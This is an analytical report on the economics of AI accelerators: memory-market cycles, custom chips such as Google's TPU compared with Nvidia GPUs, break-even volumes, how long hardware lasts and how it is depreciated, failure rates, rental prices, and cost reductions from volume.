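Memory is the best precedent for what could happen to accelerators if they became interchangeable. Three companies make nearly all the world's DRAM, and one company's standard memory works about as well as another's. Their profits depend heavily on whether there is a glut or a shortage.

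| SK hynix's results | Revenue (trillion won) | Operating margin | Revenue as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 (glut) | 5.1 | −67% | 0.6 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 24.4 | 47% | 1.9 |
| Third quarter of 2026 (shortage) | 104.6 | 80% | 5.0 |

Nam reports that SK hynix's revenue rose 328% in a year and its operating profit rose 632%. The figures for 2025 follow from these growth rates. Costs rose by only about 63% in that time, so 90% of the extra revenue was profit.

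In three and a half years, SK hynix went from selling memory at well below cost to selling it at five times cost. HBM became a much larger part of its business over that period, but new technology can't explain a swing of that size. The company made heavy losses in 2023 even though the market had only three large sellers, and its margin reached 80% in 2026 despite memory being a fairly standard product.

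If accelerators followed the same pattern, their average margin over many years would probably be well below Nvidia's 75%, but a buyer in a shortage could still pay several times the cost of production. Low prices in a glut would not last, because companies that lose money stop building factories and supply eventually becomes tight again.

Memory makers are now trying to escape this cycle. *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* (Hsiao, 2026) suggests that long-term contracts are replacing boom and bust, at least for now. SK hynix has signed agreements with 14 major customers for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. According to *SK하이닉스, 분기 매출 첫 100조 돌파…영업익 83조원 '사상 최대'* (박, 2026), the agreements usually last five years, and prices can follow the market only within an agreed range.

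A price range protects customers from the highest prices during a shortage and sellers from the lowest prices during the next glut. That could keep memory margins high for several years after supply catches up, although a customer who could buy the same memory elsewhere for half the price would surely try to renegotiate.

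## Do chips designed by their buyers make computation cheaper?

Large users that design their own chips already get cheaper computation, mainly because they avoid most of Nvidia's markup. Google pays about a third as much for its TPU v7 as buyers pay for a comparable Nvidia chip. Counting the cost of the rest of the data center, Google's computation is roughly 1.4 to 1.6 times cheaper. Companies that buy or rent Google's chips save less.

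### How a company gets its own chip

Google designs the overall architecture of a TPU. Broadcom, an American chip company, turns the design into a physical layout, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. Marvell and MediaTek offer similar services. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts Broadcom's gross margin on TPUs at around 60%, so Google pays about 2.5 times what they cost Broadcom.

Amazon bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs, so it does more of the work itself than Google does. Amazon's outside partners reportedly earn much less from its Trainium chips than Broadcom earns from Google's TPU.

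Google is now working with more partners. *Google Commits $12.2B to Marvell for Custom Silicon* (Hart, 2026) describes an August agreement between Google and Marvell to design TPU-related chips, which includes a stock warrant worth up to $12.2 billion. If competition pushed Broadcom's margin down from 60% to 40%, a TPU v7 would cost Google about $8,000 instead of $12,000.

### Prices that mean different things

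At the end of 2025, custom chips were far ahead of Nvidia's in Epoch AI's comparison of peak speed per dollar.

| Chip | Estimated price | Peak speed per dollar (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | $26,000 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia GB200 | about $37,000 | 1.8 |
| Nvidia GB300 | about $43,000 | 2.3 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about $4,000 | 4.4 |
| Google TPU v6e | about $4,100 | 5.9 |

The comparison makes the custom chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside customer, because it includes Nvidia's profit but not the profit that customer would have to pay Google or Amazon.

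The advantage is much smaller in rental prices. The investor blog UncoverAlpha reports that renting Amazon's Trainium2 gave 30–40% better price-performance than renting Nvidia GPUs of the time. Amazon probably keeps part of the saving, and the rent also covers buildings and electricity.

### Lower margins or simpler designs?

Comparing the TPU v7 with Nvidia's B200 helps separate the two kinds of saving, because the chips have similar peak speeds and the same amount of HBM. Epoch estimates that a v7 costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make. Google pays about $12,000 for it. A B200 costs $6,400 to make and sells for about $35,000.

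The v7 is therefore 2.9 times cheaper to buy than the B200 but only about 1.3 times cheaper to make. The remaining factor of 2.3 comes from its lower markup. The v7 is only about 1.1 times cheaper to make than the GB200, which runs the B200's silicon slightly faster.

The older v6e saves more through its design. It costs $1,600 to $1,900 to make and is almost as fast as an H100, but it has two stacks of HBM instead of five. Per unit of speed, it costs about a third less to make than a B200, but operators have to spread a large model over more chips.

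If Google paid the 82% margin that Nvidia earns on a B200, a v6e would cost about $9,700, and its score in Epoch's comparison would fall from 5.9 to 2.5, close to the GB300's. Trainium2's score would fall to about 0.8, assuming the $4,000 Amazon pays is all manufacturing cost.

Lower margins also affect which designs make sense. SemiAnalysis argues that Google deliberately designed the TPU v5e to be slower than the H100 and use less power. Because Google pays less for each chip, power and networking make up more of its costs, so it has less reason to maximize each chip's speed. Google also connects each TPU v7 directly to six neighbors, which takes fewer network switches than Nvidia's approach.

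### What useful work costs

Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, estimate that Google's total cost of ownership for a v7 is 44% lower than for a GB200. The v7's peak speed is about 10% lower, so each operation at peak speed costs 38% less, which makes computation 1.6 times cheaper.

Epoch's data center model gives a smaller gain. A v7 costs about $25,000 less than a GB200. If it needs as much power, replacing the 500 GPUs in each megawatt with v7s would save $12.5 million up front, or $3.0 million a year, and reduce the yearly total from $8.5 million to $5.5 million. After adjusting for the v7's lower speed, computation would be 1.4 times cheaper. The two estimates may differ because this calculation leaves out what Google saves by also avoiding Nvidia's markup on processors, switches and cables.

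Peak speeds can mislead too. Patel and colleagues explain that Nvidia and AMD calculate them from the highest clock speed a chip can reach, even if it can't sustain that speed. In tests designed to push chips as hard as possible, Nvidia's H100 generation reached about 80% of its peak, Blackwell 70–80% and AMD's MI300 series 50–70%. Real training runs on Nvidia chips typically reach about 30% of peak.

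Patel and colleagues expect the AI company Anthropic to reach 40% on TPUs because it has engineers who know them well. In that case, renting v7s would cost Anthropic 52% less per useful operation than renting GB300 systems. If both chips reached 30%, the saving would be 37%.

Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, directly measured inference (running a trained model) on several chips. They ran the same open-weight model on each chip and calculated the cost per million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. At 100 tokens per second for each user, the cost was 18 cents on Google's TPU v7, 22 cents on Nvidia's B200 and 28 cents on Nvidia's B300.

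At 20 tokens per second, the v7 processed 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 at the price an outside buyer would pay, and 77% more at Google's own cost. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* puts Google's cost at $1.03 per chip-hour, which implies a cost of about $1.21 for an outside buyer.

Nvidia won some of the comparisons. The v7 has no circuits for 4-bit numbers, so Nvidia's chips are cheaper for models that use them. GB300 racks also did about 30% more work per dollar at medium response times when some GPUs read the prompt and others wrote the answer. Google splits the work this way internally, but its public software did not yet do it well. SemiAnalysis, which published these tests, is helping to improve that software, so independent results would be useful.

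Company spending suggests a similar saving, though it may be temporary. Dean (2025) estimates in *Compute Forecast* that Google spent $22,000 on AI servers in 2024 for each H100's worth of computing speed, while Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI spent $36,000 to $39,000. For 2025, Dean projects that Google would spend only about 10% less than the others for the same speed, presumably because the others were switching to Blackwell chips.

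### How many chips pay for a design?

A custom chip has a large fixed cost, so the buyer needs enough chips to recover it:

break-even volume = fixed design cost ÷ saving per chip

Live in the Future's *Nvidia's 75% Gross Margin Created 8 Custom Chip Programs* puts the design cost at about $500 million, citing Bloomberg and other outlets. It says the full cost could be two to five times higher once testing, software and the start of production are included. These are rough figures from a weak source, and the price of each chip may already include some of the extra costs.

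The next table compares a $12,000 custom chip with a $37,000 GB200.

| Situation | Saving per chip | Chips needed to recover $0.5 billion | Chips needed to recover $2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom chip is as good as Nvidia's | $25,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Nvidia cuts its price by 30% | $13,900 | 36,000 | 180,000 |
| Custom chip does 20% less work per watt | $8,000 | 63,000 | 313,000 |
| Custom chip does a third less work per watt | None | Never | Never |

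The last two rows include the cost of the extra buildings and power that a less efficient chip needs. If Nvidia cut its price by 30% and the custom chip did 20% less work per watt, the custom chip would save no money at any volume.

Google can easily spread these costs. At three million TPUs a year, even $2.5 billion comes to about $800 per chip. A company that needs 20,000 chips would be taking a big risk, because it would break even only if the design cost stayed at the low estimate and everything went well.

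Live in the Future calculates that OpenAI could recover $500 million in 24 days if its new chip immediately halved the cost of all $15 billion of its yearly inference. OpenAI plans to expand use of the chip gradually between 2027 and 2029, so the real payback will take much longer.

Adapting software to each new type of model adds to the cost. Ibarra and colleagues report that getting the first model to run well on Google's new TPU software took hundreds of engineering hours. Some models also fit the hardware badly. The TPU v7 multiplies numbers in blocks 256 wide, so a model that uses blocks of 64 in its attention step can use at most a quarter of the circuit's capacity during that step.

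As an illustration, a company that employed 300 engineers for this work at $500,000 each would spend $150 million a year. Even if each custom chip saved the full $25,000, the company would need to use 6,000 of them a year to cover that expense.

Some designs also fail. Live in the Future reports that Meta canceled a training chip called Olympus, and Patel and colleagues described Microsoft's program as struggling in 2025. If only half of designs reached mass production, each successful design would have to cover the cost of two, which would double the volumes in the table.

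AI may be making chips cheaper to design. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, took nine months to develop, and AI models wrote more than half of its core, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño Chip Beats Nvidia on Inference Efficiency* (Hart, 2026).

### Who is using custom chips

Until recently, companies outside Google could only rent TPUs. In the second quarter of 2026, Google recorded its first revenue from TPUs delivered to customers' own data centers, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *Google 開始銷售 TPU 晶片，正式跨足半導體供應商行列* (2026). Meta now uses TPUs to run AI models in production, as Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reports. Oracle's cloud will offer them in 2027, according to Hale's *The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute* (2026).

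Switching is also getting easier. Meta's TPUs run software written for PyTorch, the framework that many AI developers already use, mostly without rewriting.

Anthropic is the most important outside customer. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that it would buy 400,000 v7s in finished racks from Broadcom for about $10 billion, or $25,000 each. GB200 racks cost $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU. Anthropic would rent another 600,000 v7s from Google for $42 billion, or $70,000 each, enough for about five years at the estimated rate of $1.60 an hour.

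An outside buyer of TPUs may pay two margins, one to Broadcom and one to Google. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that Google sells TPUs at a 30% gross margin. If Broadcom keeps 60% of what Google pays, manufacturing accounts for 28% of the final price. The combined margin would be 72%, close to Nvidia's company-wide margin of 75%, so much of the saving would go to Broadcom and Google.

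That gives Anthropic a reason to design its own chip. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) reports that the company confirmed such a plan in August. Anthropic is also a large user of Trainium and has committed more than $100 billion over ten years to computing capacity from Amazon, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic进入定制AI芯片研发阶段，三星、微软等成为潜在合作伙伴* (2026).

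OpenAI is buying chips from several companies. Broadcom helped design Jalapeño, a chip OpenAI plans to deploy at gigawatt scale. OpenAI has also agreed to use 6 GW of AMD's chips and signed a contract worth more than $10 billion with Cerebras, 虎嗅网 reports. Even if AMD's chips are no cheaper to make than Nvidia's, having another large supplier gives OpenAI more bargaining power.

Meta and Microsoft have made more progress with inference than with training. Live in the Future reports that Meta uses hundreds of thousands of its MTIA chips to rank posts and recommendations, at a total cost 40–44% lower than before. Ranking is more predictable than running chatbots, so the saving may not extend to chatbots. Microsoft runs a growing share of its AI services on its Maia 200 chip but still gets most of its accelerators from Nvidia.

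### Has Nvidia responded?

There is little sign that custom chips have made Nvidia lower its list prices. Nvidia reportedly cut the H100's price in 2024, to between $20,000 and $23,000 by one estimate that Epoch AI cites, but Blackwell was about to replace the H100, which could explain the cut. Nvidia's gross margin has stayed near 75%, and it plans to raise prices in 2027.

Nvidia may be giving its largest customers better terms by investing in them instead of cutting prices. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips before it had used any TPUs. They argue that Nvidia prefers to invest in AI companies because price cuts would lower its gross margin and alarm investors.

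Nvidia receives shares in return for investing in a customer, so the investment saves the customer money only to the extent that Nvidia overpays for the shares. The 30% figure is therefore weaker evidence than a price cut would be, and smaller customers are unlikely to get the same offer.

Nvidia has also invested in cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Lambda. Patel and colleagues argue that these investments discourage the companies from offering competing chips, which would make it harder for small customers to find an alternative to Nvidia's.

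### What a plateau would change

Custom chips would be worthwhile for more companies if each design lasted longer. Google released four new TPU systems in the past year (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). Suppose a smaller company needs 100,000 chips a year and each design costs $2.5 billion. A new design every year would add $25,000 to the cost of each chip, which cancels the entire saving in the best case above. A design that lasted five years would add only $5,000.

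Rivals would also have time to catch up, and Google's record suggests they might not need long. Google's v6e chip came close to the speed of Nvidia's H100 about two years after Nvidia released it, and its v7 came close to Blackwell's speed after about one year.

Specialized chips might still get more useful work from each watt for a while. In OpenAI's tests, the Jalapeño chip handled 1.5 to 1.9 times as much inference per kilowatt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300. Part of that lead probably comes from TSMC's 3 nm process, which is newer than the one Nvidia used for those Blackwell chips. Once every designer had access to the same final process, only the gain from specialization would remain, and Nvidia could make specialized chips too.

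More chip designs don't create more manufacturing capacity, though. According to 台灣產經新聞網, analysts cut their forecast of TPU production in 2026 from about four million to three million because TSMC didn't have enough advanced packaging capacity. Anthropic has held early talks with Samsung, a possible alternative to TSMC (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip*). Samsung also makes HBM, so a deal could help with the shortages of both memory and manufacturing capacity, but Anthropic had not settled on a design when the talks became public.

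Custom chips don't avoid the cost of memory either. SK hynix has reportedly agreed to sell Nvidia its newest HBM for $32 per gigabyte. At that price, the 192 GB in a v7 would cost about $6,100, more than Epoch's estimate for making the whole chip. A B200 has the same amount of memory, so its cost would rise just as much, and Google would still save about as many dollars per chip.

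## What is gained by keeping accelerators in use for longer?

A chip's yearly cost depends on how many years it stays in use. Epoch AI's cost model implies a life of just under six years for servers and networking. Computation would be about 1.3 times cheaper if they lasted 10 years, and about 1.4 times cheaper if they lasted 15. Owners have little reason to keep chips that long today, because new ones do so much more work per watt. Once chips stop becoming more energy efficient, owners could keep them until they wore out.

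### Spreading the price over more years

The capital recovery factor, which converts a purchase price into a yearly cost, depends on the interest rate *r* and the life of the hardware in years, *n*:

capital recovery factor = *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

The last column of the next table applies the 10% factor to the $24 million per megawatt that servers and networking cost in Epoch's model, then adds $2.7 million a year for electricity, the building and other running costs.

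| Life of the hardware | Factor at 5% interest | Factor at 10% interest | Total per megawatt a year, at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.367 | 0.402 | $12.4 million |
| 5 years | 0.231 | 0.264 | $9.0 million |
| 7 years | 0.173 | 0.205 | $7.6 million |
| 10 years | 0.130 | 0.163 | $6.6 million |
| 15 years | 0.096 | 0.131 | $5.9 million |

Keeping accelerators for five years instead of three saves more than $3 million per megawatt a year, but going from 10 years to 15 saves only about $0.7 million, partly because of interest. Investors want a return on the money tied up in a chip however long it lasts, so its yearly cost as a share of its price can never fall below the interest rate. At 10% interest, even hardware that lasted forever would cost 10 cents a year for every dollar of its price. The total would then be $5.1 million per megawatt a year, 1.7 times cheaper than today.

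Interest rates matter more for long-lived hardware. Cutting the rate from 10% to 5% lowers the yearly cost of a three-year chip by 9% and that of a 15-year chip by 27%. Lenders might accept lower rates after energy efficiency plateaus, since a chip would be safer collateral if no better one was about to replace it.

Epoch AI tested its own model in the same way. A 1 GW site costs $8.5 billion a year in the base case, about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years, and $7 billion if it lasts seven. With rounded inputs, the formula gives a slightly narrower range, from $12.4 billion for three years to $7.6 billion for seven. In both versions, a short life raises the annual cost by much more than a long life lowers it.

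### When to replace a working chip

An old chip is worth running while its operating cost per FLOP is below the full cost per FLOP of a new one. The operating cost includes the power capacity and space that the old chip occupies, because a new chip could use them instead. The old chip's purchase price doesn't matter, because that money is already spent.

In Epoch's model, keeping a megawatt of old hardware running costs $2.7 million a year, while buying and running a megawatt of new hardware costs $8.5 million a year. New chips therefore have to do at least 3.1 times as many operations per watt to be cheaper than keeping the old ones. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, new chips will reach that threshold in 3.4 years. At 29%, the lower of the two rates that Epoch's figures imply, they will take 4.5 years.

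This simple test leads owners to replace chips too early because it ignores the benefit of waiting. An owner who waits another year can buy a chip that is 29% to 40% more efficient for the same money. The full cost of a new chip should include the loss from buying it just before a better one arrives.

To allow for this, the next table compares the total cost of a long series of replacements at fixed intervals. It assumes 10% interest, no failures, and the same hardware price per watt in every generation.

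| Replace chips every | Extra cost if efficiency grows 40% a year | Extra cost if efficiency grows 29% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 28% | 39% |
| 3 years | 9% | 16% |
| 4 years | 2% | 6% |
| 5 years | less than 1% | 2% |
| 7 years | 1% | less than 1% |
| 10 years | 7% | 3% |

The extra cost is relative to the best interval, which is about 5.5 years at 40% growth and 6.6 years at 29%. Owners don't have to match it exactly, because any interval from five to seven years costs at most 2% more.

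Power and new chips are both scarce at present, and the two shortages have opposite effects on how long old chips should stay in use. If a site can't get more power, each megawatt is worth more than the cost of the building and substation, so old chips should be replaced sooner. If new chips are hard to buy, old ones should be kept longer.

Old chips also keep more of their value for some jobs than for others. Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues, in *Rearchitecting the Datacenter Lifecycle for AI*, point out that Nvidia's chips became almost 12 times as fast at arithmetic between 2016 and 2025, but their memory bandwidth rose only about fivefold. A job that depends mainly on memory bandwidth therefore gains less from a new chip. The researchers ran language models of different sizes on five generations of Nvidia GPUs and found that models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters still ran efficiently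 on older ones. The largest models ran much more slowly on the older chips, and some didn't fit in memory.

### The same rule after a plateau

Once efficiency stops improving, a new chip needs as much power and space per FLOP as an old one. Replacing a working chip then adds the price of the new one without lowering operating costs, so it can't save money, even if new chips become very cheap. An owner would gladly buy cheap chips to expand, but would have no reason to throw out the old ones.

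Wear instead limits how long chips stay in use. A new chip that lasts 10 years costs 16 cents a year for each dollar of its price. Replacing an old chip pays off only if repairs and lost output on it cost more than that. For a megawatt of chips at today's prices, the threshold is $3.9 million a year.

A plateau would also let owners charge less for the use of new chips. Today an owner has to earn most of a new chip's revenue early, before better chips reduce the value of its work. Under the assumptions of the replacement table, the owner needs $14.5 million to $17 million a year at first from each megawatt of new hardware. After a plateau, with a 10-year life, a steady $6.6 million a year would be enough.

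Rents for the newest chips could therefore fall by more than half in the years around a plateau. Much of that fall would come from earlier efficiency gains, as older installed chips were replaced with ones as efficient as the newest. Epoch calculated its $8.5 million by spreading the cost evenly over the hardware's life, so a longer life lowers that figure only by a factor of 1.3 or 1.4.

### How long companies expect servers to last

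Companies publish an accounting life for their servers, which is the number of years over which they record the purchase as an expense. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) collects these figures from recent annual reports. None of the companies gives a separate figure for accelerators.

| Company | Accounting life of servers | Recent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Generally 6 years | Up from 4 years |
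| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | From 4 to 6 years in fiscal 2023 |
| Amazon | 6 years, or 5 for some equipment | From 4 to 5 in 2022, to 6 in 2024, and back to 5 for some equipment in 2025 |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | To 5.5 years for most servers in 2025 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | From 5 to 6 years in 2023 |

These choices can change reported profit by billions of dollars. According to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, Amazon's two extensions lowered its depreciation by $3.6 billion in 2022 and $3.2 billion in 2024, and the partial reversal added $1.4 billion in 2025. Amazon attributed the reversal to the faster pace of technology, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning". Meta lengthened its estimate on the same day that Amazon shortened its own, which reduced Meta's 2025 depreciation by $2.9 billion.

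Microsoft's fiscal 2026 report did not change the company's estimate of how long its servers will last. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* reports that the company now expects its data centers and offices to last 25 years instead of 15, starting with fiscal 2027.

As with the machines in chip factories, assuming a longer life for servers in the accounts doesn't make computation cheaper unless the servers actually do useful work for longer.

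Buildings could also last longer after a plateau. Stojkovic and colleagues note that each generation of AI hardware needs more power and cooling in the same space, which makes existing data centers obsolete. If chips stopped changing, a building would still suit the servers that replaced its current ones. At 10% interest, extending a building's life from 15 years to 25 would save about $0.3 million per megawatt a year, or 3–4% of the total cost of computation.

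### The argument over two to three years

Michael Burry, the investor made famous by *The Big Short*, thinks these accounting lives are much too long. He argues that Nvidia releases new chips so quickly that the old ones have an economic life of only two to three years (Usvyatsky, 2025, *Depreciation of GPUs*). He estimates that the large cloud companies will understate their depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and so overstate their profits by the same amount.

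Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate their chips over four to six years because of how long the chips have lasted and how heavily they are used, according to National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025). Nvidia has an interest in that answer, since customers would pay less for a chip that was worthless after three years.

Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, defends the companies on different grounds. An accounting life reflects how long each company plans to use its equipment, so two honest companies can choose different lives for the same server. A company that sells its servers after three years also subtracts the expected resale price from the cost it depreciates, which narrows the gap in yearly expense between it and a company that keeps them longer. A company that chooses too long a life has to record the missed expense later, as Amazon did when it took about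 $920 million in charges for equipment it decided to retire early.

Usvyatsky also rejects the charge of fraud but is less comfortable with a six-year estimate. Companies lengthened their estimates when most of their servers still ran on ordinary processors, and they may not have reconsidered after shifting to accelerators. Usvyatsky expects companies that use six years for GPUs to shorten their estimates, as Amazon did.

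The replacement table suggests that replacing chips every two to three years is too frequent, even though a new generation comes out every year. Replacing them every two years would cost at least 28% more than replacing them at the best interval, even if efficiency grew at 40% a year. The best intervals, 5.5 to 6.6 years, are close to what the companies use. If Nvidia's gross margin fell to 50%, replacements would be cheaper and the best intervals would shorten to between 4.7 and 5.6 years, which would support Usvyatsky's view more than Burry's.

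Burry's argument about the timing of the expense is stronger. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) follows an H100 that cost $40,000 in 2023, including its share of the server and network. At the rental prices of the time, it earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. Zeoli assumes it earns about $12,000 a year for the next three years. About half of the six-year total therefore arrives in the first two years, but the usual accounting method spreads the purchase cost evenly, at $6,667 a year. This makes profits look too high at first and too low later.

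When a company buys more chips every year, most of its chips are young and look more profitable than they will over their whole lives. Zeoli calculates that depreciation equals 31% of the cash generated by a fleet growing by 50% a year, but 40% for one that isn't growing, even though the chips cost the same. After a plateau in energy efficiency, there would be less reason for rents to fall as a chip aged, so equal yearly depreciation charges would match its earnings better.

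Rajgopal (2026) argues in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that evidence that old chips still work can't settle the accounting question. A chip can run perfectly and still have earned too little to justify its price. But whether old chips still work matters a great deal for the cost of computation after energy efficiency plateaus.

### How often accelerators fail

*The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* (Sayers, 2026) repeats a popular claim that GPUs in data centers last one to three years because of constant use, heat and a lack of maintenance. Zeoli traces this claim to a single 2024 post that quoted an unnamed Alphabet engineer.

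A better-known number comes from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days, faulty GPUs interrupted the work 148 times and memory faults interrupted it another 72 times, which is about nine interruptions a year for every 100 GPUs. Meta counted interruptions, and most memory errors go away after the chip switches to spare memory cells and the job restarts, so this is not the 9% failure rate that many people have taken it for.

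Counts of replaced cards are much lower. Zeoli cites records from Delta, a university supercomputer, where operators replaced six cards in total, a rate of 0.36% a year for 448 A100s and 0.82% a year for 608 H100s. The H100 rate is based on two replacements in less than five months of use, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 V100s, an older Nvidia chip, for five and a half years, using them more than 80% of the time. Only 0.4% had a double-bit error, a memory fault the chip can't correct by itself. This is the largest and longest of these records, but it covers only one kind of fault.

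If 1% of chips failed each year, 90% would still work after 10 years and 86% after 15. If 3% failed each year, 74% and 63% would still work. Replacing failed chips would cost 1 to 3 cents a year per dollar of hardware, far less than the 16 cents it costs to own new hardware that lasts 10 years.

These rates may not hold for that long. Machines tend to fail more often as they age, and none of these records goes past six years. Newer accelerators also draw much more power than the V100. Usvyatsky suggests that constant training may wear chips out faster through heat stress, and that liquid cooling may slow the wear by keeping temperatures steady. Nobody has yet run a large group of liquid-cooled accelerators for 10 years.

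Some older chips have lasted longer. Zeoli reports that Alphabet's head of infrastructure described seven- and eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilization. Google's cloud rented out Nvidia's P100 until September 2026, nine years after its launch, and Microsoft's cloud kept the V100 for eight years. Both companies retired the chips for reasons other than failure. It is unclear how many other chips broke or were scrapped earlier, so these examples show that a long life is possible but not that it is typical.

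### What old chips earn, and why

The rent for an H100 fell steeply for two years and then rose again.

| Date | What the price measures | H100, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Rental rate | more than $8 |
| Mid-2024 | Short-term rental | $4.77 |
| Early 2025 | Short-term rental | $3.60 |
| October 2025 | One-year contract | $1.70 |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | $2.35 |
| Mid-September 2026 | Short-term rental | $2.75 |
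| Mid-October 2026 | Completed transactions | $2.74 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Advertised rates | $3.53 |

The figures up to September come from Zeoli, and those for October come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The measures differ, so only prices of the same kind can be compared. The price of one-year contracts rose by 38% in the five months to March.

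Durability can't explain that increase, because the H100 was five months older in March than in October and better chips had become more common. A durable chip may lose value slowly, but it gains value only if buyers can't get enough of better chips. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, attributes another rise in the H100's rental price, from $2.69 in early August to $3.28 in early September, to companies renting H100s because they couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newer chips.

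Amazon rented out the A100 for $4.10 an hour in 2020, and the chip now rents for $1.02 to $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year. Zeoli estimates that running one costs about 40 cents an hour, mostly for data center space. In August 2026 CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that lasts until 2029, when the design will be nine years old.

A rough calculation can show how much of these chips' value comes from scarcity. Without a shortage, a megawatt of new hardware would need to earn $14.5 million to $17 million a year at first. With 500 GPUs per megawatt in use for 70% of the year, that is $4.70 to $5.50 per GPU-hour. The next table applies this range to the B200 and scales it down in proportion to peak speed for the older chips.

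| Chip | Rent needed without a shortage | Reported rent, September to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | $4.70–5.50 | $6.75–9.52 |
| H100 | $2.10–2.40 | $2.74–3.28 |
| A100 | $0.70–0.80 | $1.02–1.58 |

The higher B200 price is from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), and the lower one is from 정. Actual rents are 1.1 to 2.3 times what the calculation requires. Some of the difference is the cloud companies' profit, and the rest is probably due to scarcity. The B200 is no longer Nvidia's newest chip, so the middle column may be too high.

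Even at 70 cents an hour, an A100 would more than cover its running cost of 40 cents. The shortage makes old chips more profitable, but they would probably still be in use without it.

Resale prices suggest a similar life. National Law Review cites reports from late 2025 that H100s sold for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. Writing off a chip's price evenly over six years would leave half of it after three, so the chips were losing value only somewhat faster than in the companies' accounts. But Rajgopal warns that few used AI chips are sold and that shortages and gluts can distort their prices. The reported prices also date from around when H100 rents were lowest.

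### What else could end a chip's life

A chip that still works can become useless if new software doesn't support it. Nvidia's CUDA 13.0 dropped support for the V100's generation in August 2025, eight years after its launch. Supporting old chips takes engineers' time, and Nvidia would rather sell new ones. If chip designs stopped changing after energy efficiency plateaued, the same software would work on old and new chips, and Nvidia would save little by ending support for the old ones.

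Memory is a more serious problem. If models kept growing, a chip from the first years of the plateau could have too little memory for them, even though its arithmetic was as efficient as ever. Its owner could use it for smaller models or split a large one across more chips, which would make it run somewhat slower. Designers could reduce the risk by fitting more memory at the start, but memory is already the most expensive part of an accelerator.

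Keeping accelerators for longer would also shrink the market for new chips. A company whose computing capacity isn't growing replaces about 18% of its hardware a year if each piece lasts 5.7 years, and 10% if each lasts 10 years. Chipmakers would have to recover the cost of their designs and factories from fewer sales, unless demand for computation grew enough to make up the difference.

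## How far do volume and experience lower costs?

Making more accelerators should make each one cheaper to make, but the saving is likely to be small compared with what buyers pay for computation. For memory chips, the best-studied case, costs fell by about 20% each time cumulative production doubled. At that rate, three doublings would halve the $6,400 cost of making an Nvidia B200. Computation would be 4–5% cheaper if Nvidia passed on the saving dollar for dollar, or about 18% cheaper if it kept the same percentage margin.

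Higher volume lowers costs in three ways, which people often treat as one. A company that sells more of one design can divide the design's cost among more chips. A large factory can make each unit more cheaply than a small one. And engineers who have already made a lot of a product find ways to waste less of it, which economists call learning by doing. These effects stop lowering costs at different times. For example, building a second, identical factory adds experience and spreads design costs further, but brings no further savings from factory size.

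### Dividing the cost of a design

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had spent more than $10 billion on its modern GPU architectures and designs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says Blackwell GPU to cost $30,000*. That figure may include more than the Blackwell generation. Divided among 5 million chips, about as many as Epoch AI assumes, $10 billion comes to $2,000 per chip, almost a third of the cost of making one.

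| Blackwell chips sold | Development cost per chip |
|---|---|
| 3 million (shipped by October 2025) | $3,300 |
| 5 million | $2,000 |
| 10 million (the design sells for twice as long) | $1,000 |
| 20 million (four times as long) | $500 |

Nvidia may well sell 10 million Blackwell chips. Sun (2025) reports that Huang expected to deliver 20 million Blackwell GPUs, compared with 4 million of the previous generation, Hopper. Epoch AI notes that Huang counts the two dies in each Blackwell package separately, so 20 million presumably means 10 million chips. Nvidia also had longer to sell Blackwell because the next generation, Rubin, was delayed. I-Connect007's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* forecast that Blackwell would make up more than 70% of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments in 2026.

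Each megawatt of equipment contains 500 GPUs, so saving $1,000 per chip lowers the upfront cost by $0.5 million and the yearly cost by $0.12 million, or 1.4% of the total cost of computation. Doubling the sales period again would save half as much.

Once chips stop becoming more efficient, a design that sells for twice as long might not sell twice as many chips. Suppose demand for computation stopped growing and owners kept their chips for 10 years instead of 5.7. They would buy 43% fewer chips each year, so a design sold for twice as long would sell 5.7 million chips instead of 5 million. The development cost per chip would fall only to about $1,750.

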